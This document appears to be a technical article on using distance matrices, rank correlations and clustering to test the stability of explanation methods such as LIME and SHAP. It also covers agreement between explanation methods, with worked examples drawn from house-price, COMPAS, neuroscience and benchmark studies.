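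A suitable control would be to run LIME on the unchanged text as many times as the search runs it on perturbed texts, and keep the lowest similarity. Rerunning LIME on the final perturbed text would also help. In one example from the 2023 paper, the word "joint" (in "joint pain") fell from third place to eleventh after "gets" was replaced with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". If "joint" stayed near third place in repeated runs on the unchanged text and near eleventh in repeated runs on the perturbed text, the replacements would be the likely cause.

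## Distance matrices over inputs and over their explanations

The tests so far make a small change to an input and compare the explanations before and after. Another approach is to check, without changing the data, whether similar inputs have similar explanations. This avoids searching for perturbations but requires a distance measure for the inputs and another for the explanations.

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, developed a test of this kind. The work is a master's thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and its three requirements for explanation methods reappear in later surveys and experiments. Honegger calls them axioms:

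- Identity: identical inputs must have identical explanations.
- Separability: different inputs must not have identical explanations.
- Stability: similar inputs must have similar explanations.

### Identity and separability

The identity axiom tests whether explanations vary between reruns. LIME fails it because it samples at random, and Honegger counts this as a failure even if fixing the random seed would make the runs agree. Honegger argues in the thesis that a method with a random element cannot be accurate. This goes too far, since an opinion poll also gives a slightly different figure each time and can still be right to within a percentage point. In addition, a method fails the axiom whether its attributions vary by 0.1% or its main reason changes with every run.

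Measuring the size of the variation is more informative. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much SHAP and LIME explanations of unchanged inputs differ between every pair of random seeds, and counts a later change as large only if it exceeds 95% of these differences. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded score for how stable feature rankings are over repeated runs, and reports higher scores for SHAP than for the other methods it compares.

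Separability rules out the constant explanation, which would otherwise look perfectly stable. But it also rejects some correct explanations. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so it fails for every pair. In Honegger's example, a fraud detector has an irrelevant weather column, and two transactions that differ only in the weather should have the same explanation. The thesis therefore limits the axiom to models with no more degrees of freedom than they need. Few real models meet this condition. A decision tree, for example, only compares values with thresholds, so it often treats two houses the same when their lots differ by ten square feet.

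The axiom is also easy to satisfy. If a method gives every input the same explanation, adding a tiny random number to each attribution makes all the explanations different without making any of them informative.

### Correlating the columns

For models that predict a number, Honegger tests stability with two pairwise distance matrices. The entry in row i and column j is the distance between inputs i and j in the first matrix, and the distance between their explanations in the second. For each input j, Honegger calculates Spearman's rho between column j of the first matrix and column j of the second. The axiom holds for input j if rho is above zero, and values closer to 1 are better.

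The choice of distance measure for explanations can determine the result. Suppose input 1 has the explanation (1, 0), and three other inputs are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from input 1. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

| Input | Distance from input 1 | Explanation | Euclidean distance from (1, 0) | Cosine distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (1.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.035 |
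| 3 | 2 | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 3 | (3, 0) | 2.00 | 0 |

The Euclidean distances between explanations increase with the distance between the inputs, so rho is +1, while the cosine distances decrease, so rho is −1. The same four explanations therefore satisfy the stability axiom perfectly under Euclidean distance and violate it as badly as possible under cosine distance.

Cosine distance also breaks separability, because (1, 0) and (3, 0) point in the same direction and so have a distance of zero. If the attributions are in thousands of dollars, adding $3,000 to a price is different from adding $1,000, so Euclidean distance is the better choice. If the user sees only percentages, both explanations appear as "100% and 0%", so a distance of zero is correct.

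A rho of −1 also makes these four explanations seem less stable than they are. They all point within 16 degrees of each other and give most of the importance to the first feature. Rho would be the same if the differences between them were a thousand times larger. It can therefore be used to compare methods whose attributions have different units, but it does not measure how much the explanations changed.

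### Results for house prices

Honegger applied the test to house sales in and around Seattle. The model, an ensemble of 100 decision trees, predicted the price from 16 features and explained 89% of the variation in prices. The table shows the results for LIME and SHAP on 5,355 test houses.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Houses that satisfy identity | 0 | 5,355 |
| Pairs of houses with identical explanations | 67 | 14 |
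| Houses with rho above zero | 5,351 | 5,355 |
| Lowest rho | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Average rho | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Highest rho | 0.80 | 0.89 |

(The thesis gives 134 and 28 identical explanations because it counts each pair twice.)

The threshold of zero is very low and hardly separates the two methods, although their average correlations differ clearly. With this many houses, two unrelated columns would usually have a rho within 0.03 of zero, so a house with a rho of 0.05 passes despite showing almost no relationship.

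LIME's average may be lower partly because its explanation of the same house varies from run to run, which changes the order of the distances. Averaging several LIME runs for each house before filling the matrix would show how much of the gap remains.

Honegger concludes that SHAP's explanations are more interpretable and more accurate than LIME's, and notes that an earlier user study also favoured SHAP. The three axioms cannot support the claim about accuracy, because a program that never uses the model and returns the input as its own explanation satisfies all of them. Its rho is 1 in every column if both matrices use the same distance measure.

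### Distances between inputs

The matrix of input distances also depends on a choice, because changing the unit of one column can change which inputs are neighbours. Take three houses:

| House | Lot size | Year built |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 square feet | 1975 |
| B | 8,100 square feet | 1925 |
| C | 8,400 square feet | 1976 |

With lot size in square feet, the Euclidean distance from A is 112 to B and 400 to C, so B is nearer. With lot size in acres, the differences in lot size almost vanish, so the distances become 50 and 1, and C is nearer. The houses and their explanations are the same, but the order of the entries in A's column reverses, and so does the sign of that column's contribution to the stability score.

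Honegger's definitions don't specify a distance function, and the description of the experiments doesn't name one or mention rescaling the columns. These choices could matter a great deal, because lot size has a standard deviation of 41,553 square feet, compared with 919 square feet for living area and 0.14 degrees for latitude. With Euclidean distance on the raw columns, lot size would account for 99.9% of the average squared distance between houses. Two houses at opposite ends of the county would count as neighbours if their lots were the same size, even though the model split on latitude more often than on any other feature.

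Some of the columns also aren't really quantities. The postcode is a label written as a number. The year of renovation is 0 for houses with no recorded renovation, so a house renovated in 1990 is 1,990 units away from them in that column.

The definitions also treat the model's prediction as part of each input. If the distances included the predicted price in dollars, it would make up about 99% of the average squared distance. The test would then mostly measure whether houses with similar predicted prices have similar explanations, which would favor SHAP by construction. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if two predictions are $400,000 apart, their 16-feature explanations must be at least $100,000 apart in Euclidean distance. LIME's attributions don't have to add up this way. The gap between 0.49 and 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that SHAP is more stable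 under small input changes.

A common remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of units, but a column that the model ignores then gets as much weight as latitude.

### Clusters instead of distances

For models that predict a class, Honegger replaces the correlation with clustering. The revised axiom requires that inputs with the same predicted class have explanations in the same cluster. An algorithm sorts the explanations into one cluster per class, and the Jaccard index measures the overlap between each cluster and the inputs that the model assigned to the matching class.

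This version does not use distances between inputs. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a class boundary should have explanations in different clusters, while two very different inputs with the same predicted class should have explanations in the same cluster. The score measures how clearly the explanations reveal the predicted class, not their stability. A program that returned one fixed list of reasons for each class would get a perfect score. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) still uses this version as its general definition, requiring comparable explanations for inputs of the same class.

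Honegger's data were hourly readings from 100 machines, with 19 features. The models predicted either no failure or the failure of one of four components. The table shows the Jaccard index for each class with two models, an ensemble of decision trees (218,115 test readings) and a small neural network (5,456 readings). The clustering algorithms were k-means, which repeatedly assigns each explanation to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the average of its members, and Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds the least within-group variance.

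| Predicted class | Trees, k-means: LIME | Trees, k-means: SHAP | Network, k-means: LIME | Network, Ward: LIME | Network, both: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Component 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Component 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Component 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Component 4 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

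For the tree model, whether LIME or SHAP looks more stable depends on how the results are combined. LIME had fewer explanations in the wrong cluster (164, against 316 for SHAP), but SHAP had the higher average over the five classes (0.98, against 0.95 for LIME). The totals mostly reflect the "no failure" class, which is hundreds of times more common than any failure. Honegger prefers the figures for each class, which seems right for a system meant to predict failures.

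The clustering algorithm matters as much as the distance measure. For component 3, the same LIME explanations score 0.94 with k-means but 0.53 with Ward's method. Honegger first tried single linkage, which merges the groups whose closest members are nearest, but it put almost all the explanations into one cluster. The k-means runs also had an advantage, because Honegger started them from the average explanation of each class, which is close to the grouping they were supposed to find.

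In the separability results for the tree model, about 10% of LIME's explanations duplicated another explanation (the thesis reports 11% because it divides by the number of non-duplicates). This is surprising because LIME gives a different explanation each time it runs on the same input. Rounding or a fixed random seed could produce such duplicates.

The figure also can't be compared with the one for houses, where Honegger counted pairs instead of explanations. DFKI's catalogue allows both ways of counting, but they can produce very different percentages. LIME's 67 identical pairs are only 0.0005% of all pairs of houses, but they could involve up to 134 houses, or 2.5% of all houses.

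Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, reused the three axioms along with other measures. They compared five explanation methods on a neural network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will keep working, and found Grad-CAM the most robust. Each explanation has 3,200 values, one for each of 20 sensor series at 160 points in time. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse, so neighbouring values tend to change together, which may help it in this kind of comparison.

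### Near neighbours have little influence

The regression version uses distances between inputs, but it provides little information about very small changes because nearly all pairs in a dataset are far apart. In Honegger's test, each house's ten nearest houses make up only 0.2% of its column in the distance matrix.

Suppose a column is in perfect order except that the ten nearest houses have the ten most different explanations. The explanation would be severely unstable, since a small change to the input in any direction would change it completely, but rho would still be 0.99.

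Even the nearest data point may be too far away to test the effect of a small input change. If the most similar applicant in a loan dataset earns $500 more, comparing the two applicants' explanations doesn't show what happens when one of them corrects a ten-dollar typing error. A high correlation between the two distance matrices shows that explanations vary in an orderly way across the dataset, but they may still jump between data points.

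One solution is to correlate only the nearest neighbours in each column. With ten neighbours, a single rho is very noisy (for unrelated columns, it would typically differ from zero by about 0.33), so it is useful only when averaged over many inputs. Adding slightly changed copies of each input to the dataset would cover smaller changes, but would again require choosing perturbations.

### Correlations that arise by chance

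Researchers can correlate all the pairs in the two matrices at once instead of working column by column. A set of n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5,355 houses give 14.3 million. These pairs are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 14.3 million independent observations would. Each house appears in 5,354 pairs, and one unusual explanation changes them all. Distances also constrain each other, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

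The Mantel test takes this into account. It keeps the input matrix fixed and repeatedly shuffles which explanation belongs to which input, moving the rows and columns of the explanation matrix together. It recalculates the correlation after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, with a correlation at least as high as the observed one. Shuffling the individual distances would be wrong because it would separate distances that involve the same explanation.

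Suppose the inputs for the four explanations in the earlier example lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Rho over all six pairs is then 0.77 with Euclidean distance (and −0.48 with cosine). A standard one-sided test that treats the six pairs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04, which many researchers would accept as significant. But there are 24 ways to assign the four explanations to the inputs, and two of them, the original and its mirror image, reach 0.77. The Mantel p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.08. With four evenly spaced inputs it can never be lower, however stable the method is.

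With thousands of inputs, by contrast, even a very weak correlation will be significant, so a low p-value shows that inputs and explanations are related but not that the explanations are stable. Honegger's columns are also not independent confirmations of each other, because any two involve the same houses.

### The same comparison in brain research

Neuroscientists have long compared matrices of this kind. They use representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described in 2008, to study how a brain area responds to a set of stimuli, such as pictures. They record a pattern of activity for each stimulus and build a matrix of the distances between the patterns, as *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains. The most common measure is correlation distance, 1 minus the Pearson correlation. Researchers then compare this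 matrix with one from another brain area, another animal or a theoretical model. They usually use only the order of the distances, according to *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024).

Some problems already studied in this field also affect explanations. One is the dependence between pairs, and *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) shows how to account for it when deciding which theoretical model fits best. Another is noise, which makes even two identical patterns look different, so raw distances are too large on average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) warns that naive estimates can be severely biased. *NeuroLens* (2026) uses Spearman's rho to compare matrices from different days and corrects for the variation within a single day.

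One correction calculates distances across separate parts of the data, so that the noise cancels out on average. It would also work for LIME if a researcher explained every input twice with different seeds. For each pair of inputs, the researcher would subtract one explanation from the other within each run, multiply the two runs' differences feature by feature, and add up the products. On average, this sum equals the squared distance between the explanations without the noise from rerunning LIME.

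The choice of measure has also changed a scientific conclusion. Some neurons in macaques respond the same way to mirror-image views of a face, such as the left and right profiles. Researchers disagree about whether a human brain area called the fusiform face area does this too. *Representational geometry*, a review, reports mirror-symmetric responses in this area and many others. Revsine, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Model for Discordant and Concordant Results in Human Neuroimaging Studies*, list six experiments, four of which found at least weak mirror symmetry in the fusiform face area. They argue that the disagreement comes largely from the distance measure and from whether researchers subtract the average response over all views when preparing the data.

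The argument starts from the observation that front views often produce stronger responses than profiles. A simplified example with two measurements per view shows the effect. Let the response be (1, −0.4) to the left profile, (3, 0) to the front view and (1, 0.4) to the right profile. (The example uses cosine distance because Pearson correlation is always 1 or −1 for two numbers.)

| Measure | Left and right profile | Left profile and front | Nearer to the left profile |
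|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.80 | 2.04 | right profile |
| Cosine distance | 0.28 | 0.07 | front |
| Cosine distance after subtracting the average | 0.53 | 1.86 | right profile |

The two profiles are close in Euclidean distance mainly because both responses are weak. Cosine distance ignores strength and compares only angles, so the left profile is closer to the front view, which is half as far away in angle as the other profile. Subtracting the average response, (1.67, 0), from each response turns the difference in strength into a difference in direction, so the two profiles are also close in cosine distance. The subtraction doesn't change Euclidean distances.

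Revsine and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated visual system with eight layers and random connections, which had no built-in sensitivity to viewpoint. They showed it photographs of faces from five angles. Whether mirror symmetry appeared in the later layers depended on the distance measure and on whether the average was subtracted. The early layers distinguished the views in every analysis, which fits what earlier studies agreed on about early visual areas. Recordings from human brains showed biases compatible with the simulation.

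The explanation does not fit every earlier result. One of the six experiments used correlation distance without subtracting the average and still found mirror symmetry in the fusiform face area. Another used both correlation and Euclidean distance and found no mirror symmetry with either. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* cites both the evidence for mirror symmetry and the objection to it, but does not settle the matter.

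Subtracting the average from explanations can change the result in the same way. In the earlier example with four explanations, the average attribution is 1.65 for the first feature and 0.125 for the second. After subtracting these averages, the cosine distances from the first explanation are 0.12, 0.21 and 1.96 instead of 0.035, 0.009 and 0, and rho changes from −1 to +1.

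## Distance matrices over explanation methods and over models

A pairwise distance matrix can also compare explanations of the same input from several methods or several models. Because the input does not change, these comparisons do not measure stability directly. But they depend just as much on the distance measure, and many people take agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is reliable.

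### Six measures of agreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most took disagreement to mean different top features, different signs or a different order. Differences in the attribution values hardly mattered to them, because 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods are not directly comparable.

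Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. In the table, d is the number of features and k is the length of the top list. The chance levels assume that the orderings are unrelated and that positive and negative signs are equally likely.

| Measure | What it measures | Chance level | With d = 7 and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features in common (top-k intersection) | k/d | 0.71 |
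| Sign agreement | the same, but the sign must match | k/(2d) | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | the same, but the rank must match | 1/d | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, but rank and sign must match | 1/(2d) | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 1/2 | 0.50 |

They then compared six methods in all 15 pairs: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations), the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used data from COMPAS and German Credit, news articles from AG News and photographs from ImageNet. Each cell of a matrix shows the average agreement between two methods over the test data.

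COMPAS has seven features, and each top-feature list contained five of them. For a neural network on these data, the methods scored slightly higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other four measures. These two measures also have the highest chance levels. Two unrelated explanations would share 71% of their top five features on average. Any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6.

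Chance levels also complicate comparisons between datasets. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest the larger number of features as a possible reason. With more features, the score expected by chance alone falls from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05 on German Credit.

For the news articles, Krishna and colleagues used the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, which they read as disagreement on more than 90% of the top features. This overstates the disagreement. With 44 words the chance level is about 0.02, so a score of 0.1 would be more than four times chance, although on COMPAS it would be below chance. Rank agreement also counts a word as a mismatch if it only moves from fifth place to sixth. The gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input shared 61% of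 their top 11 words, against 25% by chance.

On COMPAS, rank agreement fell as the top-k list got longer. With d features, its chance level is 1/d for every k, so chance doesn't explain the fall. The methods agreed more about the first places than about the lower ones. Feature agreement would be a poor guide here, because its chance level rises with k and it always reaches 1 when the list includes every feature.

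For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions of an image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. Krishna and colleagues infer that disagreement may depend on how finely the explanation divides the image, but the two comparisons also involve different methods. Adding up the pixel attributions within each region and comparing those totals would separate the two possible causes.

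### Methods that answer different questions

Some disagreements between explanation methods on COMPAS appeared under every measure and for every model. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, but both disagreed strongly with integrated gradients and with the gradient multiplied by the input. Those last two methods also agreed strongly with each other.

A linear model shows why explanation methods can rank features differently. Let f = 2x₁ + x₂, and let the input be (1, 5). The gradient is (2, 1), so x₁ ranks first. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give (2, 5), so x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature, while the other two methods measure how much each feature contributes compared with a value of zero.

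Sarpong and Commey therefore consider disagreement informative only if the methods share the same baseline, path, treatment of absent features and way of perturbing the input. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to the treatment of absent features and to interactions between features, and looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. In its toy model, x₄ enters only through the term 2x₄, but each treatment still gives it a different attribution because it is correlated with another feature.

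Agreement between methods is just as hard to interpret. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so their results are not independent. If both filled in absent features in the same misleading way, they would agree on a misleading explanation.

Models can even be trained so that explanation methods agree more about them. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with an added penalty for disagreement between the gradient and integrated gradients. On Californian house data, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79% (from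 0.12 to 0.58 in Kendall's tau). Schwarzschild and colleagues note that more agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable, and that increasing it lowers accuracy somewhat.

People have little basis for choosing between explanation methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

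### Kendall's tau or Pearson's r

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation makes methods look more contradictory than they are. Most words in a text have attributions close to zero, and small differences between those attributions scramble the ranks. They give an example with two methods, A and B:

| Word | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 |
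| old | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| great. | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both methods attribute the positive verdict almost entirely to "great". But they rank the other six words in opposite orders, which reverses 15 of the 21 word pairs, so Kendall's tau is −0.43, while Pearson's r is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues prefer r because it depends on the relative sizes of the attributions.

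The same example also supports the opposite view. Without "great", r falls from 0.99 to −1, so a single word produced the entire agreement. If one word dominates each explanation, r mostly measures whether it is the same word in both. With n words, r is close to 1 if the word is the same and close to −1/(n − 1) if it is different, or −0.17 for seven words. Knowing whether the words match is useful, but r would be just as high if both methods gave a huge attribution to a full stop.

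Jukić and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and two SHAP variants on four text datasets, using two classifiers, an LSTM (an older type of language network) and DistilBERT. Pearson's r was higher than Kendall's tau in every comparison except for one pair of methods that agreed perfectly. They take this as evidence that minor differences had lowered tau.

However, part of the gap is only a difference in scale. For normally distributed data, tau equals (2/π) · arcsin(r), which is smaller than r whenever r is between 0 and 1. The table shows the results of this formula for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on the LSTM.

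| Dataset | Pearson's r | Tau expected from r | Tau observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences) | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On the first two datasets, scale explains nearly all of the gap. On IMDB, tau is clearly lower than expected, which fits the argument about unimportant words, since long reviews contain many of them. However, TREC also shows a gap, even though its questions are short.

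A higher score is in any case no evidence of a better measure, because a measure that always returned 1 would show the most agreement of all. The choice matters more where it changes a conclusion. Jukić and colleagues also trained the models with conicity, a penalty that stops the internal representations of the words in a text from all pointing in the same direction. They report that this increased agreement between methods under both measures, but the results for the LSTM are mixed:

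| Dataset | Tau without conicity | Tau with conicity | r without conicity | r with conicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| IMDB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

On SUBJ the penalty reduced agreement according to tau and increased it according to r. On IMDB it did the reverse.

Schwarzschild and colleagues use both Pearson's r and Spearman's rho in their training penalty instead of choosing one. They show two explanations with a rho of 1.00 but an r of −0.83. The attributions in the two explanations have the same sizes but different signs, and rho doesn't reflect the difference because it is computed from a ranking that ignores signs.

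Two methods can disagree and both be correct, as with the linear model above, whose two rankings answer different questions. This is a counterexample to the reasoning Jukić and colleagues describe for such comparisons, which is that a trained model can have only one true ranking of the words, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Perfect agreement can be equally uninformative. DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant had a tau and an r of 1 on the LSTM, probably because the two methods do almost the same calculation there.

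### A worked example that does not reverse

Distance measures can also compare each method with a reference explanation rather than with another method. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) gives an example meant to show that the choice of measure determines which method ranks higher. The reference is (0.32, 0.20, 0.42), and the two candidates are (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). According to Akhavan Rahnama, the first candidate is closer to the reference under Spearman's rho, while the second is closer under Euclidean and cosine similarity.

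The numbers do not support this. The first candidate has a rho of 1 and a cosine of 0.99, and the second has a rho of −1 and a cosine of about 0.81. The Euclidean distances are 0.179 and 0.335 (the paper gives 0.28 for the second). The first candidate is better on all three measures. The paper labels the distances as similarities, which may have caused the mistake for Euclidean distance, since a larger similarity would be better.

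The choice of distance measure can still affect the result. In the loan example, the explanation that kept the order of the features scored better on Spearman's rho, while the one whose numbers had changed less scored better on Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

Akhavan Rahnama suggests rank-based measures for tabular data, because users usually see the features sorted by importance, and thinks cosine similarity may suit text and images better. The result also depends on the reference explanation. For logistic regression, some researchers use the model's weights as the true explanation, and others multiply each weight by the feature's value. The first choice favours the gradient and the second favours the gradient multiplied by the input, whatever the distance measure.

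### Equally accurate models

Rows and columns can also stand for models. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 text classifiers on AG News. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. They kept the models whose accuracy was within 5% of the best one, and the outputs of these models were nearly indistinguishable. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set.

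They explained the same inputs for both models in every pair, whenever the two models predicted the same class. They used Euclidean distance and feature disagreement, which is 1 minus feature agreement. The top list held about a quarter of the features on every dataset, so unrelated explanations would have a feature disagreement of about 0.75. This makes the datasets easier to compare than in the 2022 study.

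In most cases the two kinds of measure gave very different averages. Either kind could show more difference between the models, depending on the dataset and the explanation method. Müller and colleagues advise against relying on either kind alone.

The averages are hard to compare, however, because the measures have different units. The study also divided the Euclidean distances for KernelSHAP and LIME by the largest one observed. The Euclidean distance between gradients depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two models predict a class with probability 0.99, and the slopes of their logits are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The gradients of the probability are only about 0.03 apart, although the models rely mainly on different features. At a probability of 0.5, the same slopes give a distance of 0.71.

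A second experiment shows the effect of the measure more clearly. For each model, Müller and colleagues ranked all ten pairs of explanation methods by similarity. By Euclidean distance, the gradient and integrated gradients were the second most similar pair for every model on all three tabular datasets. By feature disagreement, the same pair typically ranked last on two of those datasets, dry beans and breast cancer.

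Scale probably explains this reversal. Suppose the gradient is (0.02, 0.01), integrated gradients give (0.01, 0.02) and KernelSHAP gives (2, 1). The first two explanations are 0.014 apart because their numbers are small, even though they rank different features first. The gradient and KernelSHAP explanations have the same proportions but are 2.2 apart.

Scale may also be why the Euclidean rankings of method pairs varied less from model to model. The average Kendall's tau between two models' rankings was 0.69 to 0.95 for Euclidean distance and 0.63 to 0.67 for feature disagreement. These averages are probably too high, because Müller and colleagues included only correlations with a p-value below 0.05. With ten items, that excludes any tau between about −0.5 and 0.5, including those for pairs of models whose rankings were nearly unrelated.

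Some of the differences between models may come from variation between repeated runs of the same explanation method. Müller and colleagues measured this variation first, by running each sampling method ten times on the same input and calculating the average distance between the results. The table shows this distance for KernelSHAP.

| Dataset | Features | 25 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
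| Dry beans | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 83,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Radar signals | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.16 |

KernelSHAP fits a regression with one unknown per feature. With fewer samples than unknowns, many solutions fit equally well, which probably explains the very large distances. The software Müller and colleagues used defaults to 25 samples. They used 300 to compare models, but at that setting reruns on the news articles still differed by 0.95 on average. The number of samples needed also varied between models with the same design and training data.

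When equally accurate models have different explanations, the explanations need not be wrong, since the models may reach their predictions in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and attributes the differences in their explanations to the hypothesis class, the family of functions a model belongs to. This cannot be the only cause, because the networks in the 2023 study belonged to the same family within each dataset, and different starting weights were enough to change their explanations.

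The six agreement measures can also hide such differences. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) considers two linear models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3). The first feature matters 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and 1.7 times as much in the other. Any explanation gets the same scores whichever model's weights serve as the reference, because both sets of weights have the same order and signs.

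Rawal and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how well its top features alone predict the model's output. They find the data points most similar on those features and check whether the model's predictions for them match. The method needs no reference explanation, but it has a similar limitation. It uses only which features rank highest, so it scores the explanations (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) identically. It also cannot distinguish two models that make the same prediction for every data point.

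### Which stability measures rank methods alike

A matrix can also compare the measures themselves. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark that ranks 17 explanation methods for image models under 20 measures. Six of the measures concern stability: the local Lipschitz score, max-sensitivity, the three relative stability scores, and continuity, which shifts the input sideways in steps.

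The table ranks five methods by stability on ordinary images, where 1 is the most stable. Raw attention uses the weights with which a transformer combines parts of an image.

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| GradientSHAP | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
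| Raw attention | 10 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 4 |

Integrated gradients is the most stable method under two of the six distance measures and below average under the other four. LIME's poor result is the only one that holds under five of the six.

Klein and colleagues found that the local Lipschitz score and max-sensitivity rank methods similarly, as do the three relative scores. Spearman's rho, calculated from their published rankings, measures the strength of this agreement. The benchmark also covers volumes (such as medical scans) and point clouds (objects represented by points in space).

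| Measures compared | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz and max-sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Relative input and relative output | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Local Lipschitz and relative input | −0.04 | −0.21 | 0.42 |
| Local Lipschitz and continuity | −0.24 | −0.45 | −0.10 |

The pattern suggests that the distance between explanations matters more than the quantity in the denominator. The three relative scores have different denominators but share the percentage change in the attributions, and they rank the methods almost identically. The local Lipschitz score and relative input stability both divide by the change in the input but compare the explanations differently, and on images their rankings are unrelated. (The tests also differed in the noise they added, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

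Percentages give extra weight to attributions near zero, which puts methods with sparse heatmaps at a disadvantage. The LATEC results fit this. The five methods with the sparsest heatmaps on images rank 11th to 15th on relative input stability, and GradientSHAP, which has the most diffuse heatmaps, ranks first.

Klein and colleagues warn that a study with only a few similar measures can favour some methods by accident. They recommend using many measures and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. An average over all six still gives half the weight to the three relative scores, which provide nearly the same information. Weighting the three groups equally (local Lipschitz with max-sensitivity, the relative scores, and continuity) would move raw attention from joint third to eighth.

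Rankings also do not show how stable the methods are in absolute terms. *XAI-Units* (2025) likewise points out that, without known correct attributions, most evaluation measures show only how a method compares with other methods.

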